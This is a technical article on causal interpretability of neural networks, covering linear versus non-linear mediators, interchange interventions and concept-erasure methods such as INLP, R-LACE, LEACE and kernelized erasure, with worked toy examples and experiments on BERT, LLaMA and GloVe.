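# Non-linear mediators: extending causal analysis of neural representations beyond linear subspaces

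## Representations, mediators and what makes one linear

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. In causal interpretability, researchers change some internal quantity while the network runs and record how the output changes. If it changes as they predicted, they have evidence that the input affects the output through that quantity, which they call a mediator. Most of these experiments look only for mediators that are directions or flat subspaces in the space of activations. A non-linear mediator does not take either form, so these experiments would miss it.

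### One sentence inside a language model

A language model takes text and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. A competent model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key", and a lower one after "The keys". *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for language models, uses this pair of prompts to explain how experimenters intervene on a network.

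At each layer, the model computes a vector h, often with thousands of entries, for the last word of the input. This vector is the layer's representation of the input, and each entry is a neuron. A concept is a labelled property of the input. The concept here is grammatical number, which is singular for "key" and plural for "keys".

To test whether h encodes grammatical number, a researcher collects the representations of many singular and plural subjects and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the neurons, w·h + b, and predicts "plural" when the sum is positive, so its decision boundary is flat. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can learn a curved boundary.

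### Mediators and the indirect effect

A probe reads the representation and leaves the model alone. Measuring a mediator means interfering. Let x be the input, z the candidate mediator and m some number computed from the output, such as the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". In the survey's first version, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) define the indirect effect of z as

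$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where z₁ is the value that z takes in an ordinary run on x, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter forces on it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. On "The key" the model gives "is" 0.60 and "are" 0.10, so m is 0.50. The experimenter reruns the same input but sets z to the value it would have had for "The keys", and now "is" gets 0.25 and "are" 0.35, so m is −0.10. The indirect effect is 0.50 − (−0.10) = 0.60. Suppose that really changing the word to "keys" brings m down to −0.60, a total change of 1.10. Then forcing z alone reproduces 0.60 of that 1.10, and the rest travels by some other route or depends on several changes at once. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.)

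The model's entire state at some layer is a trivially good choice of mediator z. Replacing it with the state for "The keys" gives exactly the output for "The keys", because the later layers receive nothing else. But this doesn't explain how the model handles number, so researchers look for the smallest part of the state that still mediates the effect.

The formula doesn't require that piece to be a neuron, a direction or a subspace, and Mueller and colleagues note that mediation analysis has no theoretical restriction to linear variables. In practice, the difficulty is carrying out the "do" operation, which sets z to a new value. If z is a weighted sum of neurons, the experimenter can do this by moving h along a line. If z is a non-linear function of h, many different changes to h would give it the value z₂, and the experimenter has to choose one that disturbs nothing else.

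### Taking a concept away, or giving it another value

Concept erasure removes a concept from a model's representations to test how the model behaves without it. The crudest way to remove information is ablation, which sets a neuron to zero or to its average over many inputs, regardless of what the neuron encodes. More targeted methods change the representations so that a probe can no longer predict one chosen concept, and are designed to leave the rest intact. If grammatical number is erased and the model has no other way to determine it, the model should assign about equal probability to "is" and "are" after "The key".

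Erasure results can mislead, because a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the erased concept. Setting a neuron to zero is arbitrary if its activation is usually, say, 4, and later layers may never have received that value from it. Mueller and colleagues also describe a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may lower the probability of "is" after "dog", even though the neuron has no general role in subject-verb agreement.

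A counterfactual edit changes the concept's value to test what happens. The experimenter makes the singular representation plural and lets the model continue. The hypothesis predicts that the model will now assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Damage alone is more likely to disrupt the output generally than to produce this specific change.

The most common version is the interchange intervention. Run the model on "The keys" and record z; run it on "The key", overwrite z with the recorded value, and see what comes out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that this keeps z to values that some actual input produces, which a zero ablation does not. (The combination of a plural z with an otherwise singular vector may still be one that no input produces.)

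The same method works with several mediators at once. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to read a string of symbols and repeat it. Suppose a network reads "X d Y c" in one run and "b 4 a 1" in another. If it stores each position in a separate variable, then copying the variables for positions one and three from the second run into the first should make the network output "b d a c". The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

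Interchange interventions are more precise than ablation, but they need pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else, and they find only the components that respond to that contrast. Ablation needs no pairs and finds more components, including many irrelevant ones.

### Encoded is not the same as used

Suppose two neurons in a layer both encode grammatical number, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural, but later layers read only the first. A probe trained on the second neuron will predict number perfectly, yet changing that neuron does not affect the output, so its indirect effect is zero.

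Conversely, if an experimenter erases only the first neuron, the model no longer gets agreement right, but a newly trained probe can still recover number from the second. The accuracy of this probe, called leakage, measures the information that the erasure left in the representation. It does not directly measure how the model was using that information.

Geiger and colleagues include this distinction in their account of representation. For part of a system to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. An interchange intervention can cause a misrepresentation deliberately. If an experimenter forces a plural value into the run on "The key", the model answers "are", and the experimenter knows exactly where the error came from.

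Most probing papers test only the first condition. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing therefore finds many false positives, which are subspaces that correlate with a concept but do not mediate anything. They add that in trained search methods, including those that optimise interventions directly, the added module may learn the concept on its own instead of extracting it from the model.

### What "linear" commits one to

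A linear mediator is a direction or linear subspace of the representation, and it need not line up with individual neurons. A researcher can rotate the space until a two-dimensional mediator occupies the first two coordinates, swap those coordinates between runs, and rotate back. A non-linear mediator's value is a non-linear function of the representation, and no linear subspace isolates it. The second condition matters because a plane that contains a concept may also contain several other things the researcher did not mean to change.

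The linear representation hypothesis says that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and distinguishes a strong reading from a weak one. The strong reading is that networks encode all their features linearly, which a single counterexample would refute. The weak reading is that they encode some features linearly, which is hard to refute, and there is now little reason to doubt it. The two readings are easy to confuse. Finding a direction for sentiment requires only the weak reading, but concluding that a concept is absent because a search of every subspace found nothing assumes something close to the strong reading.

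A second ambiguity is whether the hypothesis is about reading a concept or writing it. It can mean that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a fixed vector to h changes the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a proof by Park and colleagues that the two versions coincide under a suitable choice of inner product (the rule that defines angles and lengths), but the proof covers only a model's last layer.

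*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe's weight vector need not match the direction in which a feature changes. Suppose the step from singular to plural is the vector (1, 1), and the probe's weights are also (1, 1). If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the step becomes (2, 1), but the weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors no longer point the same way, although only the units have changed. A probe's weight vector is therefore a poor default for the direction in which to edit, even when everything is linear.

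### Three things that go by the name "non-linear"

If two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they agree, then the concept's value is their product. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other, and any straight line puts at least one point on the wrong side. Both classes average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other, a common way to find a concept's direction, gives no direction. The plane of the two coordinates contains the concept, but an interchange intervention on the whole plane copies both coordinates as well as their product, so anything downstream that depends on the first coordinate alone changes too.

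Whether a computed result counts as non-linear depends on which layer one examines. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that compares inputs for equality. Its first layer computes x₁ − x₂ in one unit and x₂ − x₁ in another and replaces negative results with zero. The two units therefore sum to the absolute difference of the inputs, which is zero only when the inputs are equal. A linear probe can read "same or different" from this sum, but no linear probe can do so one layer earlier.

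Whether a representation is linear also depends on how the property is labelled. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move, and these reached 99 per cent. If whose stone it is and which colour is to move are each written as +1 or −1, a stone's colour is their product, so the first probes were trained to predict a product of two simpler properties.

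A network can also encode a concept in the magnitude of an activation. Suppose it stores two digits in one activation, the first at full size and the second at a tenth of it, so that 3 followed by 7 becomes 3.7. Changing the 7 to a 2 means subtracting 0.5. Swapping in the activation from another run replaces both digits, because the 7 has no axis of its own. Csordás and colleagues found a many-dimensional version of this in their repeating networks, which scaled each symbol's vector according to its position. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, swapping one linear subspace per position almost never produced the right string. Edits that replaced a symbol at the scale of its position succeeded 83 and 87 per cent of the time. Networks with 1,024 units did have a separate subspace for each position, so networks may learn to distinguish positions by scale when they have too few units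 for separate subspaces.

The remaining case is a curved set inside a linear subspace. The standard example is the circle on which some language models place the days of the week, described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Capturing the day requires a plane rather than a single direction, and replacing the contents of the plane replaces the day. By the definition above, the plane is a two-dimensional linear mediator. Yao and colleagues likewise treat the circle as compatible with linearity, and Geiger and colleagues classify such features as multi-dimensional and linear. The curve still matters when moving a representation gradually from Monday to Thursday, because the straight path between them leaves the circle.

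### The survey's claim

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues wrote that most causal work had used linear representations as its units of analysis, although non-linear probes often extract concepts more easily and non-linear erasure tends to outperform strictly linear erasure. For the claim about erasure, they cited a kernel method from 2022 and a gradient-based method from 2023. Their example of a feature that departs from the usual form was the days of the week, arranged in a circle. The version published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026 keeps the claim but replaces this example with features encoded by magnitude. These are a better example of non-linearity, but they come from the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, not from a language model trained on text. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in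 a pretrained large language model.

The evidence behind the survey's claim is mostly about encoding. In the equality network, a non-linear probe could read "same or different" from the inputs before the network had computed anything, because the probe would do the comparison itself. When a flexible probe extracts a feature better than a linear one, it may also be doing some of the computation itself. Similarly, an erasure method that prevents flexible probes from recovering a feature may be removing information that the model never used. To show that a model uses a non-linear mediator, researchers have to change the mediator's value and get the predicted change in the output.

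## Linear erasure and the encodings it misses (2020 to 2023)

Methods for erasing a concept became faster and more exact between 2020 and 2023, but nearly all of them aimed only to stop linear probes from finding the concept. Researchers also used these methods to test whether a model needs a concept. This test can give false positives, because erasure can damage features that merely correlate with the concept, and false negatives, because erasure can leave intact a concept that the model reads non-linearly.

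### From repeated projection to a closed formula

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the direction that the probe reads, and trains a new probe on what remains. For a concept with two values and a probe whose weight vector w has length one, each representation x becomes

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

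For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), the point (2, 1) moves to (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum w·x′ is now zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell the labels apart. A different linear probe may still work, so INLP repeats the procedure, removing one dimension each round, until no new probe predicts the label better than always guessing the most common one.

The main trial used GloVe vectors, which represent each English word as a fixed list of numbers. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a word leans male or female fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still predict gender with accuracy well above chance.

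INLP deletes more than it has to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead set up a game between an eraser and a probe:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^{\top} P x_n\right)$$

Here yₙ is the concept label of representation xₙ, and ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. The probe chooses weights θ to minimize the total loss, while the eraser chooses P, a projection that deletes k dimensions, to maximize it. Such projections do not form a convex set (the average of two is usually not a projection), which makes the game hard to solve. The R-LACE method therefore lets P be any average of such projections, a set called the Fantope. It alternates gradient steps for the two players and moves P back into the set after each step.

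They compared the methods on short biographies encoded by BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words. Before erasure, a linear probe identified the person's gender 99.3 per cent of the time. Deleting the single direction that R-LACE found reduced this to 52.5 per cent, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.1 to 78.9 per cent. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to have the same effect on gender, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9 per cent.

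*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when the representations of all its classes have the same mean. "Guarded" has a precise meaning here: no linear predictor gets a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. (With a convex loss, the penalty for an average prediction is never more than the average of the penalties.)

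If all classes have the same mean, a linear predictor has the same average score on every class, because its average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, a constant predictor that always outputs this average score has an average loss no higher than the linear predictor's.

For the other direction, start logistic regression from the best constant guess, with weights of zero. If p is the share of inputs with concept value Z = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

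$$p\left(\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid Z = 1]\right)$$

If the class mean differs from the overall mean, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step in the weights beats the constant guess.

The theorem shows why INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. Take two classes whose means differ by (2, 1), and a probe with weights (0.5, 1). Deleting the probe's direction leaves a difference of (1.2, −0.6), so a second probe can still find the concept, and deleting that probe's direction too removes the whole plane. Deleting the direction (2, 1) instead makes the means equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this kind of projection with 35 rounds of INLP and found that it protected about as well against linear probes while disturbing the remaining space less.

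Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and the concept label, and LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible edit:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

The whitening matrix W rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P picks out the part of the whitened data that covaries with the label. LEACE converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that guard the concept, LEACE changes the representations least in mean squared distance, whichever inner product defines the distance. For a concept with two values, it deletes at most one direction, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it deletes none when the covariance with the label is zero.

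### Erasure as a causal test

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to erase the property with INLP and measure how much worse the model gets at its task. They applied this method to BERT, with word prediction as the task. In the main experiment, they erased a grammatical property from BERT's last layer and passed the result to the part of the model that chooses a word.

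Any change to a representation can worsen a model's performance, so the experiment includes two controls. The first deletes the same number of directions as the targeted erasure, but chosen at random. If this worsens performance as much as the targeted erasure does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. The second restores the erased label by attaching a learned vector for the correct label to each representation and retraining the output stage. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property alone was enough to explain the damage.

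The table gives some of the results, in per cent, for words that BERT could see in its input. Without any intervention, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, erasure | Word accuracy, label handed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
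| Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

Part of speech is the clearest positive case. Erasing it lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random deletion, and returning the label restores the lost accuracy. A probe can also find the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing that information does not lower accuracy. Erasing grammatical relations lowers accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent, but random deletion on the same scale lowers it almost as much, so little of the fall can be attributed to losing the relations. When the word is hidden from BERT, as in its training, erasure and random deletion both leave accuracy at 4.67 per cent.

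*LEACE* reran a version of the part-of-speech experiment, intervening on one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the representation by 360, while LEACE reduced it by 17. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the effect of random deletion. Their control seems to have corrected for much of the collateral damage from INLP, whose raw curve would have led a reader to pick the wrong layer.

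### Damage to features that merely correlate

Random deletion doesn't control for a probe's use of features unrelated to the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that a probe may use such features even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training points. If an unrelated feature also predicts the concept at those points, tilting the boundary to use that feature widens the margin.

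An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose the first coordinate encodes profession and the sign of the second encodes gender. The training points are (1, 1) and (1, 3) for one gender and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) for the other. A probe that reads only the second coordinate classifies every point correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (1, 1) does too, but its margin is about 1.41, so training favors it.

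To remove gender, INLP now deletes the direction (1, 1), which moves the point (1, 3) to (−1, 1) and the point (1, −3) to (2, −2). The two people these points represent had the same profession value, so a classifier that read only profession treated them alike. After the deletion, the same classifier assigns them different professions because of their gender.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, INLP removed more of the task features as the concept's correlation with the task grew, until the task classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When they applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept, the classifier became either less accurate or dependent on the concept. In amnesic probing, that drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had used the concept.

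LEACE avoids the repeated projections, but its guarantee still requires zero covariance between the concept and every coordinate. If profession correlates with gender in the data, any method that achieves linear guardedness must change the profession coordinate. LEACE makes the smallest such change, but it uses only means and covariances, which are not enough to separate coordinates that encode gender from those that merely correlate with it.

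### Four points on a plane

The opposite error can occur with the earlier example of a concept that is the product of two coordinates. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have concept A, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have concept B, and all four are equally common. The network's later layers output the sign of x₁x₂, so their answer depends only on the concept. Ordinary network components can compute this because |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| equals 2x₁x₂ at all four points, and they can build each absolute value as the equality network does.

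Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded. The covariance in LEACE's formula is zero, so LEACE leaves every representation unchanged. INLP with a logistic-regression probe also removes nothing, because the probe's best weights are zero. An analyst who follows the usual procedure sees a probe at chance and a network whose answers don't change, and wrongly concludes that the network neither encodes the concept nor uses it. The network is a counterexample to Elazar and colleagues' argument that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

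A linear threshold can still get three of the four points right without contradicting the guarantee, which concerns loss rather than accuracy. The rule "A if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" fails only on (−1, −1). A logistic predictor with the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 makes the same predictions, and its cross-entropy loss is about 0.31 on each of the three correct points and 3.05 on the wrong one, or 1.00 on average. Always answering "50 per cent" gives a lower loss of 0.69. The INLP paper defines guardedness by accuracy, and by that definition these points are not guarded. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns that a linear score can still be informative despite equal means when it is measured by how well it ranks pairs of examples.

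An interchange intervention can reveal the concept if the experimenter swaps the right variable. In the table below, the current run is (1, 1), and the experimenter copies a value into it from each of the four possible runs in turn. The answer should match the concept of the run that supplied the value. One column shows the results of swapping x₁ alone. The other shows the results when the experimenter first rewrites each point as (x₁x₂, x₂), swaps the first coordinate, and converts back to the original coordinates.

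| Other run | Its concept | Swapping x₁ alone | Swapping x₁x₂ and converting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | (1, 1), answer A | (1, 1), answer A |
| (−1, −1) | A | (−1, 1), answer B | (1, 1), answer A |
| (1, −1) | B | (1, 1), answer A | (−1, 1), answer B |
| (−1, 1) | B | (−1, 1), answer B | (−1, 1), answer B |

Swapping x₁ alone gives the right answer half the time, no better than doing nothing, while swapping the product always gives the right answer and leaves x₂ unchanged. Converting back only requires dividing the new product by x₂, which is never zero, to get x₁.

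No single direction, x₁ or any other, succeeds on more than half of the pairs with different concepts. A slanted direction such as (0.87, 0.5) gets 75 per cent right over all sixteen pairs of runs, but its improvement over x₁ comes from pairs that already share a concept, where the swap should change nothing.

The non-linear swap can also have side effects. It keeps x₂ fixed and changes x₁ whenever the concept changes, which disturbs any other part of the network that uses x₁ alone. The coordinates (x₁x₂, x₁) would instead keep x₁ fixed and change x₂. Choosing the coordinates also relied on knowing what the network computes. Researchers don't start with that knowledge for a real network, so they would have to learn the coordinates from data.

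The example does not depend on exactly equal means, which seem unlikely in real data. If (1, 1) has probability 0.4, (−1, −1) has 0.1, and the other two points stay at 0.25, the mean of A becomes (0.6, 0.6) while the mean of B stays at (0, 0), so LEACE has a direction to delete. It moves both A points to (0.3, 0.3) and the B points to (1.3, −0.7) and (−0.7, 1.3). The means are now equal, and linear guardedness holds. The product is still positive for A and negative for B, so the network still gives the right answer every time. Because the erasure changed the representations and passed its own check, the analyst has more reason than before to conclude, wrongly, that the network ignores the concept.

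A null result from linear erasure may mean that the network does not use the concept, or that it uses an encoding of the concept that the erasure did not remove. *LEACE* states that the second explanation can be ruled out if the predictors that cannot recover the concept after erasure are expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors are less expressive than most of the computation that follows an intermediate layer.

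The example proves that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that there is no a priori reason to expect networks to encode concepts linearly. That is a fair reason to look for non-linear encodings, but one could equally say that there is no a priori reason to expect networks to use products of coordinates.

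### Do later layers read linearly?

A defender of linear methods can reply that erasure only needs to stop the network itself from using a concept, and that networks process their representations with weighted sums. The INLP paper makes this argument for the last layer of a classifier, which is linear and so cannot use gender if gender cannot be linearly predicted from its inputs. The R-LACE paper accordingly advises passing erased representations only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. *LEACE* extends the argument to whole networks, suggesting that non-linear erasure may be unnecessary because researchers can usefully describe networks as encoding features in linear subspaces.

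How far this holds at the last layer depends on the number of outputs. If the layer computes a single score, that score has the same average for both values of the concept. A second linear predictor that reads the score gains nothing, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. (Thresholding the score into a yes or no breaks this, as the three-out-of-four rule shows.)

The protection can fail when a classifier has several outputs. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this in a 2023 paper on log-linear guardedness, which is guardedness against logistic and softmax classifiers. A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *LEACE* cites that paper for the result that a multiclass classifier's probabilities can leak the erased concept to a second classifier that takes them as input.

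In the four-point example, suppose the last layer has four outputs with weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At (1, 1) the scores are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the first two outputs together receive 79 per cent of the probability. They also receive 79 per cent at (−1, −1), but only 21 per cent at each of the two B points. A weighted sum of the probabilities therefore separates A from B perfectly, although no linear predictor using the original coordinates can do better than a constant guess. The layer's behaviour depends on the concept, even if the layer arguably never uses it, since it takes x₁ and x₂ as separate inputs and only its outputs, taken together, reveal the product. Linear erasure would not change this behaviour. A language model's last layer assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of words, so it belongs to the multiclass case.

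The reply is even weaker at intermediate layers, because most parts of a network take weighted sums and then apply a non-linear function. For the four points, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 or −2 for A and always 0 for B, so its average is 0 for both. Many networks then replace negative results with zero. This raises the average for A to 1 and leaves B at 0, so the concept is linearly readable again after one non-linear step.

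When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, new linear probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. In some cases, probes did better on later layers than on the erased layer. The erased vectors probably still identified the word, so later layers could have recomputed that "dog", for example, is a noun. The recovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean that BERT had a non-linear variable for part of speech. Elazar and colleagues say that they removed only linearly present information, and that better non-linear methods could replace INLP in the same test.

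One way to deal with the recovery is to erase the concept again at every layer. *LEACE* does this with a procedure it calls concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited representations on, fits the next eraser to the result, and repeats this through the last layer. Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is the best evidence here for the defender, because it shows that these models depend heavily on something linearly readable that covaries with part of speech. It is harder to tell how heavily, because erasure can also do other damage. An older linear method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24 in the same experiment, which *LEACE* attributes to greater collateral damage. LEACE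 itself raised the loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 one gets by guessing from word frequencies alone. A model that lacked only part of speech could still use word frequencies, so some of that loss must come from other damage.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the models use a non-linear encoding of the same concept. Scrubbing would leave such an encoding intact, even if linear erasure had a large effect. *LEACE* notes a related problem, that training a network with the scrubbing permanently in place might lead gradient descent to encode the erased concept in a completely non-linear way.

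## Erasing a concept in kernel space (2022)

Linear erasure leaves the four points unchanged because both classes have the same average position. If each point had a third coordinate equal to x₁x₂, the averages would differ and a linear method could delete that coordinate. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues generalized this idea in a method called KCE. It gives each representation many non-linear coordinates, deletes one direction among them, and then looks for a vector in the original representation space that matches the result. KCE often prevented the kind of classifier it targeted from predicting gender, but most other non-linear classifiers could still predict it.

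### Kernels and feature maps

A feature map φ turns a vector into a longer one whose entries are functions of the original entries. For two coordinates, one such map is

$$\phi(x) = \left(1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2\right)$$

A linear classifier on φ(x) can have curved boundaries in the original plane. On the four points, the last coordinate is √2 for concept A and −√2 for concept B, so that coordinate alone separates the classes.

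Long feature vectors soon become impractical. A word vector with 300 entries has 45,451 features of this type, and about 4.6 million if the map also includes products of three entries. A kernel avoids writing them out. It is a function κ(x, y) that gives the dot product φ(x)·φ(y) directly from x and y. For the map above, multiplying out the brackets shows that

$$\kappa(x, y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y) = (x \cdot y + 1)^2$$

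This is a polynomial kernel of degree 2. It gives 9 for any of the four points paired with itself and 1 for any two different points.

A kernel classifier scores a new point with a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. If the A points have weight 1 and the B points −1, the score at (1, 1) is 9 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 8, and the score at (1, −1) is 1 + 1 − 9 − 1 = −8. The classifier separates A from B without computing the product x₁x₂ as a feature.

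The same procedure works when φ(x) has infinitely many entries. The best-known case is the RBF or Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. γ controls how quickly it falls. The space containing a kernel's features is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS.

### Playing the erasure game with a kernel

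In R-LACE's linear game, the eraser and the probe use the representations only through dot products, so a kernel can replace each dot product. Ravfogel and colleagues first prove that for every local optimum of the new game, another with the same value exists in which both players use only weighted sums of the training examples' feature vectors. The eraser's direction then has the form w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and choosing it means choosing one number αᵢ for each training example. After the eraser deletes w, the similarity between two points becomes

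$$\kappa_w(x, z) = \kappa(x, z) - \frac{\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\kappa(x_i, x)\right)\left(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\kappa(x_j, z)\right)}{\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\kappa(x_i, x_j)}$$

The weights are the same as before, 1 for the A points and −1 for the B points. Each sum in the numerator is 8 or −8, and the denominator is 32. The similarity of (1, 1) to itself falls from 9 to 7, its similarity to (−1, −1) from 1 to −1, and its similarity to each B point rises from 1 to 3. The classifier's score at (1, 1) is now 7 − 1 − 3 − 3 = 0, and it is also 0 at the other three points.

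Two problems make this game hard to play directly. It isn't convex in α, and Ravfogel and colleagues put the cost of computing the loss once at order N⁴ for N training examples. There are N² pairs of examples, and they write the numerator above as a double sum with N² terms for each pair. With the 7,350 training words in their main experiment, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ terms. (This count seems too pessimistic. The numerator is a product of two single sums, so a program that stored those sums would need only about N² operations. The lack of convexity would remain.)

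The paper solves both problems with the Nyström approximation, which reconstructs the full table of similarities from a limited number of landmark examples. It gives every word an explicit vector of 1,024 numbers, and the dot products of these vectors approximate the kernel. R-LACE can then run on these vectors as it does on ordinary representations. Preparing L such features takes about L³ + L²N operations, and each training step takes about L². The game produces a projection P that deletes one of the 1,024 dimensions.

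The erasure worked inside this feature space. A new linear classifier trained on the erased features identified gender with 50.59 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.58 per cent for always guessing the more common gender.

### The pre-image problem

An edited feature vector is of little use in a network whose next layer takes an ordinary representation as input. The experimenter therefore needs a pre-image, a vector whose features equal the edited ones. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of kernel methods, states that an exact pre-image typically does not exist, so one can only approximate it.

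In the four-point example, erasing the concept sets the last coordinate of φ to zero, so the features of (1, 1) become (1, √2, √2, 1, 1, 0). A pre-image would need x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0. But the first two equations imply that x₁x₂ is 1 or −1, so no point in the plane has these features.

KCE approximates the pre-image with a neural network f, which takes the original vector and outputs an edited one. Ravfogel and colleagues train it to minimise

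$$\left\| P\phi(x) - \phi(f(x)) \right\|^2 + \left\| (I - P)\,\phi(f(x)) \right\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the edited vector's features are from the erased ones. The second measures how much of the edited vector still lies in the deleted direction. The network has two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, and adds its output to the original vector, so it only has to learn the change.

The minimum for the four points can be found by hand. The loss for (1, 1) is lowest at (0.69, 0.69), where it is 1.84, and the other three points shrink towards the centre in the same way. The product x₁x₂ is now 0.48 for A and −0.48 for B, so the same polynomial kernel still separates the classes perfectly, even though the kernel and projection are exact and the map back is the best possible. Sending both (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 0) would make them indistinguishable, but the loss at (1, 0) is 3,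 because the first term also penalises losing x₂.

A more accurate method for finding pre-images would not necessarily help. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, describe earlier approaches as unstable, sensitive to their starting point or dependent on a second learning problem. They derive a closed formula for kernel principal component analysis, which compresses data in feature space. The formula recovers each ordinary coordinate from the feature vector by a dot product. If we apply the same principle to the erased features of (1, 1), we recover x₁ and x₂ from the second and third entries, which the erasure did not change, and get (1, 1) back. N'konzi and Klus designed the formula for reconstructing data, where recovering the original point would be ideal, but here it undoes the erasure.

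The second and third entries also cause a problem if someone uses the erased features directly, without mapping them back, because a classifier can recover the concept by multiplying those two entries. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes the more general criticism that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against adversaries that are linear in that same space.

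### Gender in GloVe vectors

The main experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. To obtain labels, Ravfogel and colleagues projected every word onto the direction from "she" to "he" and took the 7,500 words at each end. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel, including the linear one, predicted these labels with over 99 per cent accuracy.

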